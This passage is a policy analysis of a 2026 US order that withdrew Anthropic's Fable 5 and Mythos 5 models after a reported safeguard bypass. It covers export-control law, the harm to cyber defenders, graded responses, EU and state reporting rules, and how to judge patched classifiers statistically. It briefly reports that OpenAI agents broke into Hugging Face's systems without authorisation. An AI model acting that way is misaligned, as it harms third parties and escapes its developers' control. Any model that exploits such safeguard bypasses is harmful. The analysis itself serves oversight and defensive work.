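The administration's best argument for the June order is that officials couldn't wait for proof. Amazon had warned them, and as an investor in Anthropic it had little reason to exaggerate. The NSA had also reportedly told them that the guardrails could be removed. An attack on the banking system might do permanent damage, whereas Anthropic could restore the model as soon as officials were no longer worried.

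Officials also had reason not to rely on Anthropic's own judgement. The company earned money each day the model stayed online, while most of the harm from an attack would fall on other people. Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably find a universal bypass eventually, so a report of a serious one was plausible.

This is a good argument for withdrawing a model for a few days. It weakens as people have time to test the finding, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. The administration has not published any test from that period showing that the bypass was as dangerous as it feared. It may have had classified evidence, but outsiders can't assess whether that evidence justified the longer withdrawal.

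The argument also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards for the vetted organisations that used it, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. Officials may have included Mythos 5 because they were separately worried about who was on Anthropic's access list, or about foreign military intelligence obtaining the technology. Those concerns might justify checking the list, but they have little to do with the bypass.

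### Would the same standard halt every release?

Anthropic objected mainly to the standard the order implied. It argued that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every safeguard in use is vulnerable to narrow bypasses.

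The administration never announced a rule that any bypass leads to withdrawal. Anthropic's objection to such a rule is correct, since testers have found at least narrow bypasses of all the leading models. But the administration says this bypass removed the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted cyber skills of Mythos, which would make it far more serious than the usual narrow finding. Whether the objection applies here therefore depends on whether Anthropic's view of the disputed facts is right.

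A more plausible rule would withdraw a model only if the bypass gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Most models would stay available under that rule, because a stronger or less guarded rival usually exists. The most capable model would still be at risk of withdrawal, since even a narrow bypass might unlock a task that no other public model can do. Anthropic's objection therefore still partly applies, because companies would hesitate to release anything better than what is already available.

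The decision should depend on how large the gain from the bypass is and how many people can use it, as in the severity scales. If the gain is small and only one research team can use the bypass, that is a reason to write a patch quickly. The government doesn't seem to have applied a fixed standard, since a universal bypass of GPT-5.5 in April led to no comparable order. This inconsistency gives Anthropic a better complaint than its prediction about the whole industry does.

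### The harm to defenders

Withdrawing a model can also help attackers if defenders relied on it more than attackers did. Alex Stamos made this case in an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The letter asked them to lift the controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, SC Media reports. It had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

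The argument against restricting access is strongest when attackers already have good models of their own. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that we should assume adversaries have frontier models or slightly older ones, and that the policy restricts defenders but not attackers. Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that open Chinese models weren't far behind Fable 5 at analysing flaws. He described a race to fix flaws before adversaries could use the ones they were stockpiling.

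Withdrawing a closed model does stop attackers who rely on it, so Capdevielle's contrast is too sharp. Many criminals use closed commercial models, as logs recovered by Cisco show. His point holds better for well-funded states and for people running open-weight models, whom an order against Anthropic can't affect.

The letter also says that losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 harms defenders, which doesn't fit easily with its claim that other available models can do what Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers. If the alternatives are just as good, defenders can switch to them. The letter says that Fable 5's guardrails were a "source of humor in the cyber community on launch day", which suggests that many security professionals weren't getting much out of the model.

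The two claims are compatible if they apply to different models. The claim about alternatives concerns the simple flaws in the Amazon report and supports keeping Fable 5 online. The claim about harm is much stronger for Mythos 5, which had no obvious substitute and which the vetted defenders could use without the cyber safeguards. On this reading, the part of the order covering Mythos 5 did the most damage to defence and the least to address the bypass.

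Stamos also feared a lasting effect, telling Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". Events since then suggest otherwise, because American companies have kept building models for this work, although they reserve the strongest versions for people they have approved. In August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions for vetted defenders. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* that in early November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised research into software flaws.

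### If weaker models can do the same

Much of the case against the June order depends on the claim that the bypass added little because weaker models could find the same flaws. Moussouris made this claim most clearly in an interview quoted in Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*. She said other models often look for security flaws when simply asked, so nobody needs a bypass to get that help from them.

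If other available models can do everything the bypass unlocks, withdrawing Fable 5 does almost nothing for security, because an attacker can switch to one of them. But it is hard to tell from a demonstration whether other models can do all of it. A demonstration covers only a few tasks, and the easiest tasks to demonstrate are often ones that weaker models can do too.

Comparing models only on the task used to demonstrate a bypass can be misleading, as OpenAI's results for Astra show. Irregular, a security lab, tested Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. If somebody demonstrated a bypass of Astra's safeguards on a challenge that both models can solve, a comparison on that challenge would show no capability gain. Yet the same bypass might also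 work on at least 52 challenges that Astra solved and Sol didn't. Neither side is known to have tried the bypass of Fable 5 on tasks harder than those in the original demonstration.

Cost can matter even when two models produce the same result. Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. On that estimate, an attacker with a fixed budget could attempt roughly three times as many break-ins with Astra. Someone comparing single outputs would miss this difference.

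The claim that weaker models could do the same work is a good reason to doubt that there is an emergency, but it can't rule one out until somebody has tested the bypass on difficult tasks. Until then, restricting the hardest cyber functions would be easier to justify than withdrawing the model or doing nothing, because weaker models are least likely to be able to perform those functions.

### CNAS's ladder of responses

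CNAS argued for graded responses while Fable 5 was still offline. Once the government has judged how severe a bypass is, CNAS would have it match the response to the risk. The list has four changes to the model or its availability, in increasing order of strength:

1. Patch the reported bypass.
2. Correct the safeguards more broadly, so that related bypasses stop working too.
3. Require users to verify their identity.
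4. Cut off public access.

Helping likely targets strengthen their defences, which CNAS also suggests, is the only response that still works after attackers have switched to another model.

CNAS does not say how severe a bypass must be to justify each step. A reasonable starting point would be to patch a bypass that unlocks only material available elsewhere, and to cut off access if a public prompt lets anyone run long attacks that no other model can manage. Most disputes would be about cases in between, such as a universal bypass that one trusted laboratory has kept secret. In that case, a patch and closer monitoring might be enough, with identity checks ready in case the technique leaks.

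Stronger steps can also be faster than weaker ones. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours, whereas a broad redesign of its classifiers took about a year. A government that started with the weakest response and worked upwards could lose time in a serious case. It may be better to start with a strong measure and relax it as evidence arrives. This is roughly what happened after the June order, when approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before the public regained access to Fable 5.

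Restricting access to verified users wasn't an option for Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so an order about foreign nationals became a shutdown for everyone. A company that already had many verified users could have kept serving them. Building a verification system takes time and money, but a developer that waits for an emergency to start building one will have to choose between leaving its model open to everyone and withdrawing it.

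A proportionate response therefore depends on preparation as well as judgement. OpenAI could restrict access to Astra much more precisely than Anthropic could restrict access to Fable 5, because OpenAI already had verified groups and several refusal settings. Such controls can make officials too willing to restrict access, since a measure that affects few people attracts few complaints. That is a reason to give each restriction a review date, particularly when it applies to defenders who have no comparable model.

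### Restrictions before a bypass

Several developers narrowed access later in 2026 because of what their models could do, not in response to a reported bypass. The delay to Astra was one example. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had acted without authorisation, which fixing a safeguard bypass would not prevent.

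Chinese companies reduced the cyber skills of the models themselves. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Alibaba kept the weights of its newest Qwen model private, so people could no longer download the full version.

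These changes followed a government proposal in October to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The same month, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The companies were responding to both political pressure and evidence of misuse, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

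Removing offensive skill from an open-weight model before release reduces what an attacker gets even if every safeguard fails, but it is uncertain how much a developer can remove without harming defence. In August, Z.AI instead reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems, giving them a chance to make repairs before it published the weights.

A company that keeps the weights private, as Alibaba did, can still patch, restrict or withdraw the model if somebody finds a bypass later. Private weights are a disadvantage for people who need a model they can run and modify themselves, including researchers like Brown who turned to open models after closed ones refused to help with their work.

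DeepSeek might also stop publishing weights for models at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous field, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* ("China is worried about safety too"), an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. The company would make an exception if its analysis found a safety margin and it documented that margin internally. Outsiders may struggle to check the margin. The article also cites an October study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies.

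## What can governments require or order?

The US government could cut off Fable 5 in June 2026 because export-control law lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. Lawyers doubt that this law covers a model that customers only use over the internet. Laws written specifically for AI mostly require developers to report harm, so developers usually don't have to tell a government about a bypass that hasn't caused any.

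### How a letter can stop a product

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, normally publishes rules on which goods and technologies need a licence. It can also require a licence for a particular export by sending one company a private "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, and that broader public restrictions often follow. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that a letter avoids the delay of ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft and invites comments.

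Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was far broader than these because it required a licence for every foreign person in the world. According to Mayer Brown, it relied on two legal provisions.

One rule, BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that they will serve military intelligence in certain countries. The rule names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers countries such as Iran and North Korea. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive skills give officials some factual basis for worrying about those countries. But the firm knows of no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person.

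The government could defend the breadth of the order by arguing that one limited to the listed countries would miss a Russian intelligence officer using an account in Canada or Germany. However, this argument depends on Fable 5's safeguards being weak, since working safeguards would block the officer's dangerous requests as they would anyone else's. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, concludes that Commerce would have to justify a blanket ban by showing that the guardrails were insufficient, which depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

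The military-intelligence rule also made a licence hard to get, because BIS reviews applications under it with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense when the customer may be a hostile military's intelligence agency, but here it applied to everyone outside the United States, which made the licence requirement close to a ban.

The letter's other basis was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. In the text reproduced by LegalFix, the section allows interim controls and gives "informing a person that a license is required" as an example. This helps the government's case, but the controls apply to technology that officials have already identified under an earlier part of the section, and that process includes a notice and comment period.

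Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as emerging technology and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, has said that the order needed no interagency review, so Commerce apparently thinks it can impose an interim control before the identification process has taken place.

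### Is using a model an export?

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind, called a deemed export, counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Who counts as foreign depends partly on immigration status. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, people with green cards and protected persons such as refugees and people granted asylum are exempt, but tourists, students and business visitors are not. Anthropic would therefore have needed to know its users' immigration status as well as their nationality to keep serving people in the United States.

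A person who prompts Fable 5 and reads the answer may have received an export, depending on what the government is controlling. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

| What is controlled | Why it might count as an export | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's weights | Anyone who has them can run the model | Customers never receive them |
| The model's answers | An answer could contain information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks | The letter named no answers and no such items |
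| Access to the running model | A user gets the model's help without holding the weights | BIS has treated remote use of software as a service |

The model's weights fit the law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

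Controlling the model's answers would address officials' fears more directly, since an answer can contain a working exploit. Anthropic could also have tried to comply with an order limited to exploit code by tightening its classifiers instead of taking the model offline. But according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter clearly targeted the models themselves. The essay adds that answers nobody has generated yet may count only as "potential access", which BIS has said is not a release.

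Controlling access has the widest reach but the least support in past practice. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote access to software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions since, and they were still on the bureau's website at the end of June.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce would reply that enough access to a model amounts to a transfer of the technology, because someone can train a new model on a large number of its answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' skills by querying them systematically.

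The essay argues that this probably wouldn't work, because the rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports. A skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules don't treat handing over object code as a release. The possibility of distillation seems no stronger a reason to find a release.

The object-code comparison applies only to foreigners inside the United States, since sending object code abroad can still be an export. For a user in Toronto, the analysis depends on what has left the country, which is only the model's answer and not the model itself.

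A bill in Congress would remove much of the doubt by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and Latham & Watkins reports that it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both see the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That reading is reasonable, though legislators sometimes pass a law to settle whether a power already exists rather than to create a new one.

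On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible". Lawyers who wrote after the letter was published were more sceptical. The order's weakest point is probably that it treats ordinary access as an export. It also applies a rule about a few countries' military intelligence worldwide, which is not much easier to defend.

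### Other powers the government could have used

Sanctions law is one alternative. The Treasury already bars Americans from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia, so it has more experience than BIS in controlling services. But the Harvard Law Review notes that the main sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which might include an AI model's answers. It also notes that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of BIS's "is informed" letter.

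Commerce could also have put models on its public control list. The Biden administration created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. Mayer Brown suggests using a holding category, 0Y521, once officials have worked out which technical features concern them. Publishing a control would take longer than sending Anthropic a private letter, but every developer could then see which capabilities worry the government.

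### Appealing against the order

An "is informed" letter takes effect without a hearing, and any appeal is decided within the same department. Under BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, anyone directly and adversely affected by one of the bureau's administrative actions has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security. The Under Secretary decides whether to hold an informal hearing and must give written reasons for the decision, which is final, within a "reasonable time". The letter stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it.

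The rules list several actions that can't be appealed, including new regulations, but "is informed" letters aren't among them, so Anthropic could probably have appealed until 27 July. The appeal would have gone to Kessler, who would have had to overrule his superior, Lutnick, to grant it. Talking directly to officials was more promising, and it produced a result before the appeal period ended.

Companies have less protection in court against export-control decisions than against those of most federal agencies. The export-control statute (text on GovInfo) exempts most decisions under it from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that normally lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers under the statute or violated the Constitution. The government may show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company.

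Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, took this route before Anthropic did. It sued on 23 June and asked the court to strike down the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the case may end without a ruling on whether access is an export. If it does, the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

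In their letter, the House members also requested the technical evaluations behind the order, the names of the bodies that prepared them, and any comparison with other public models. They asked when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether officials had given the company the factual basis for the concern and a chance to fix the problem, and what would lead Commerce to lift the order. Commerce doesn't have to answer any of these questions in an "is informed" letter.

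### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed a much milder executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells agencies what to do but imposes no duties on developers.

It gives officials 60 days to set up a classified process for testing the cyber skills of AI models. The NSA's director then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Officials also have to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can:

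- ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies as covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose which partners get early access

An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR Group, a lobbying firm. The firm also notes that the final version gave the Commerce Secretary a role in the consultations.

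The order also states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence for releasing an AI model. Lutnick's letter did not literally contradict this, because it relied on export-control law. But a company reading the order on 3 June would reasonably have concluded that it could sell its model without a federal licence, and by 12 June Anthropic needed one to serve foreign customers.

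Companies can also feel less free to refuse a voluntary request after an episode like this. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer, which it doesn't name, released new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company called this a short-term step and said it was the best path to wider release within weeks. It may have agreed with the government's reasons, but it also knew that Fable 5 was still offline.

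The framework's main gap in dealing with bypasses is that it covers only the period before a model's release. The government gets access to the model in that period, and testers may find bypasses. But the order doesn't mention bypasses, and it sets out no procedure for handling one reported after release.

Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, working with the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning for software flaws to avoid duplicate work, checks that reported flaws are real, decides which ones need fixing most urgently, and helps distribute the patches.

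The Treasury's clearinghouse collects flaws in ordinary software, while the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would collect bypasses. The Treasury's could still limit the damage from a bypass. If attackers used a bypassed model to find flaws in banking software, it could warn the banks and get the patches to them.

Two other parts of the order affect the choice of response. One directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Withdrawing a model works against that aim. The other directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution doesn't restrict a model's legitimate users, but it comes after the harm and does little against attackers in countries that won't extradite them.

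In June the White House was also reportedly working on a standard for grading the severity of bypasses, but it doesn't appear to have published one. The closest public reference to one is in Lutnick's letter of 26 June. According to Axios, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" but didn't explain what these were. The severity scales published since then came from industry.

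### What the EU can demand

The European Commission has much clearer powers over general-purpose AI models than US officials had in June, and it has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer (Article 91). If the documents aren't enough or it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). It can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

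A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). Under the Act, a demand to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If these powers had been in force in June and the Commission had received the Amazon report, its natural next step would have been to test Fable 5. Testing is a better way to settle whether a bypass matters than exchanging phone calls, but it would be too slow if attackers were already using the bypass against a power grid.

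Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. The Act defines these by their results, such as deaths, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show compliance, sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
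| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A bypass that has caused no harm doesn't fit any of these categories, but another provision of the Code might cover it. A company that signs must update its model's safety report if it has good reason to believe that its argument that the risks are acceptable no longer holds. A universal bypass of a cyber-capable model would probably meet that test, because the argument depends on the safeguards, but a narrow bypass that gives attackers nothing new probably wouldn't.

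### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law's list of incidents covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries caused by stolen weights or by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only the last doesn't require harm. In a bypass, a user deceives the model, so the finding that Amazon's researchers reported would not have counted as an incident.

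SB 53 may still affect bypasses indirectly. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework promised to investigate every reported bypass within a week, California could penalise it for failing to do so, which gives careful companies a reason to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting period to 72 hours. Its final version follows California's law closely, so a harmless bypass probably doesn't have to be reported there either.

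It makes sense to leave harmless bypasses out of these laws, because testers constantly find narrow ones and an emergency office that received a report of each would soon stop reading them. But a universal bypass can be dangerous for weeks before anyone uses it, which is when a warning is most useful. Requiring developers to report only bypasses that reach a high severity level would give that warning with far fewer reports, provided that someone other than the developer could check the level.

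### A standing process under CAISI and the NSA

CNAS wants the government to have a permanent procedure for handling bypasses, run by CAISI and the NSA. The agencies would reproduce and grade reported bypasses, and meet model developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. They would also share their findings across government and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the security risk.

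The proposal would have helped in June, because someone would already have had the job of asking for the written report and running the technique on other models.

Sending bypass reports to the NSA would create a conflict of interest. The agency breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so it has its own uses for software flaws and for ways of getting a model to find them. Companies might hesitate to give it a working bypass, particularly one that also works on their competitors' models. CAISI could hold the reports and ask the NSA only for technical advice, which would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

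Giving the agencies authority over disclosure is also risky, because officials could keep an embarrassing bypass quiet indefinitely. Coordinated disclosure is meant to prevent software vendors from doing the same. A researcher who has waited a reasonable time for a fix should be able to publish a general warning without a permit. A time limit on any official request for silence would also help.

CAISI would also have to sort reports before testing any, since one bug bounty for AI models already receives hundreds each month.

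CNAS acknowledges that its process would only inform decisions. An administration that wanted to act against a company could still ignore the assessment and send another letter. Doing so would be more awkward if the agencies had published at least a summary of their findings, but CNAS's proposal doesn't require them to.

### A statutory power to block releases

Anthropic wants Congress to let the government block unsafe releases. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes that the government should be able to stop a model if third-party assessment finds "unacceptable risks". He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued after the order, the company repeated its support for such a power but said the process should be transparent,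 fair, clear and based on technical facts.

Anthropic asked for the government to have a power to block models, then objected when the government blocked Anthropic's model. These positions can be consistent, because Anthropic objects mainly to how officials used their power, and a company can support a power with rules while opposing one without them. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress would have to set standards and define a process if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off.

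The most serious objection to Anthropic's proposal is that the process would be too slow. An independent assessment takes days at best, while an attacker with a bypassed model might need less than an hour to write an exploit. A law that required the full process before any restriction would prevent officials from acting in time in the worst cases, and they would probably fall back on export controls. Congress could instead allow a short emergency order that expires automatically, perhaps after a week, unless an independent tester confirms the danger. The developer would see the evidence on the first day. If the evidence was classified, a representative with a security clearance would see it instead.

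Others will object that a blocking power favors large companies. Anthropic can pay for third-party assessments and employ staff to deal with regulators, but a smaller competitor may not be able to. A high capability threshold would exempt most small developers, but not any that built a very capable model cheaply. A statute can't guarantee fair treatment, since officials would still judge what counts as unacceptable, but it could at least require them to give reasons and let the company challenge their decision in court.

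Passing the Remote Access Security Act without any of this would make matters worse in one respect, because BIS would gain clear authority over access to hosted models, which its June order most lacked, but would still have no standard for when a bypass justifies using it. Without a new law, Commerce could publish guidance, as Just Security suggests, on what threat it was addressing, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models face the same restrictions.

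## What must be shown before general access is restored?

Nobody appears to have published a test that a withdrawn model must pass before the public can use it again. Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026 after Anthropic trained a classifier against the reported bypass, CAISI tested the new safeguards, and Anthropic made several promises to the US government. Most of the known promises are too general or too private for outsiders to check whether Anthropic kept them.

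### Lutnick's two letters

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in two letters to Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer. Fortune (2026) reports that Brown met Lutnick during the negotiations, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role that helped reduce friction. Commerce doesn't appear to have published either letter in full, but journalists who saw them quoted the main passages.

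The first letter, dated 26 June, removed the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the danger that the technology would reach people who shouldn't have it) and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios, which saw the letter, said it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

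The second letter, of 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to tell it about any malicious activity. Asokan (2026), in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, quotes a third promise, to "proactively detect and address security risks". Lutnick prefaced this promise with "among other things", so Anthropic may have agreed to more than the public knows.

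Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane objects in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he gave no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice or hearing.

### Technical conditions and promises

Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments on 30 June. The table combines it with the quoted parts of Lutnick's letters.

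| Term | Kind | Public source | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block the technique in the Amazon report | Technical | Anthropic | Little without the technique; Anthropic reports over 99% blocked but no number of trials |
| CAISI tests the old and new safeguards | Technical | Anthropic | Only Anthropic's one-sentence summary of the result |
| Detect and address security risks | Promise | Lutnick | Very little, because the wording is so general |
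| Work on protocols and standards for releases | Promise | Both | Only what the two sides publish |
| Report malicious activity to the government | Promise | Lutnick | Nothing, unless one side discloses a report |
| Give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards | Promise | Anthropic | Whether either side confirms it at each launch |
| Notify officials of significant bypasses and share the new safeguards for testing | Promise | Anthropic | Nothing, unless one side discloses it |
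| Provide staff and computing power for joint research | Promise | Anthropic | Little, because Anthropic named no amounts |

The early-access promise covers models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic also promised to show officials its reports on attackers' activity before publishing them, and to join the clearinghouse for software flaws set up under the June executive order.

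None of these terms has a public pass mark. The 99% figure is a result, and Anthropic doesn't say what result would have kept Fable 5 offline. According to Fortune's unnamed sources, officials had told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. That condition left the officials to decide when the company had done so.

The quoted parts of the letters don't mention the classifier either. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick wrote on X that the withdrawal followed an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. The new classifier was the most obvious change since 12 June, so it was probably a condition in practice.

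### CAISI's verdict

Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Its post doesn't describe CAISI's methods, give the number of attempts, or explain how the two versions compared. Other accounts of the test, including Spencer Fane's, repeat the verdict from Anthropic's post.

If CAISI's verdict also covers the old safeguards, CAISI thought highly of the version its own department had forced offline. That would fit Anthropic's view that the Amazon finding was a borderline case in a strong system, but it is harder to reconcile with the NSA's reported warning that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away. The two agencies may have tested different things, or Anthropic may have summarised CAISI's findings favourably.

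CAISI is a more credible judge of the patch than Anthropic, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls and was negotiating their removal. CAISI could make its verdict more convincing by publishing the number of attempts and the kinds of attack, without revealing the bypass technique.

### Why Mythos 5 returned first

Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back five days before it. The 26 June letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but only on Anthropic's own services. Anthropic promised to restore it on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible", without giving a date.

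This order makes sense because the two models rely on different protections. Anyone can open an account and use Fable 5, so its safety depends heavily on the safeguards that officials doubted. The safety of Mythos 5 depends mainly on who has access, which officials could settle by approving a list of users. A bypass would also give those users nothing they don't already have.

The list also covered the approved organisations' foreign employees, so Anthropic no longer had to verify each user's nationality. It gave officials control over the choice of partners, the subject of their earlier dispute with Anthropic over Mythos. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

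The first letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use the more guarded model but not the less guarded one.

An approved list is only as safe as the accounts on it, and it leaves many defenders out. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced at launch that the company would "soon" widen access to Mythos 5 through a broader programme. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the model instead came back to a smaller group than before. By November Anthropic was offering Mythos to companies in the US and abroad.

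OpenAI followed a similar order with GPT-5.6, but without a withdrawal. On 26 June it released the model to a small group of vetted partners, after delaying the full public launch at the government's request. Axios reported that OpenAI said such government reviews were not sustainable.

### What 300 blocked attempts prove

Suppose a tester tries a patched bypass 300 times and the classifier blocks every attempt. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of no successes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For *n* attempts without a success, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*.

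This is limited reassurance, because an attacker needs only one success. The table shows the highest plausible success rate given each test result, and what that rate would mean for an attacker who gets 100 independent tries.

| Test attempts, all blocked | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
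| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

The last column gives the worst case consistent with the test, and the true chance may be far lower. But a government that wanted to be 95% confident that this attacker had less than a 5% chance of succeeding would need nearly 6,000 test attempts without a success, or about 58 for each try the attacker gets.

A block rate such as "over 99%" is hard to interpret without the number of trials. If 2 of 300 attempts got through, the classifier blocked 99.3%, but the true bypass rate could plausibly be as high as about 2%. If 20 of 3,000 got through, the block rate would be the same, but the upper limit would be just under 1%.

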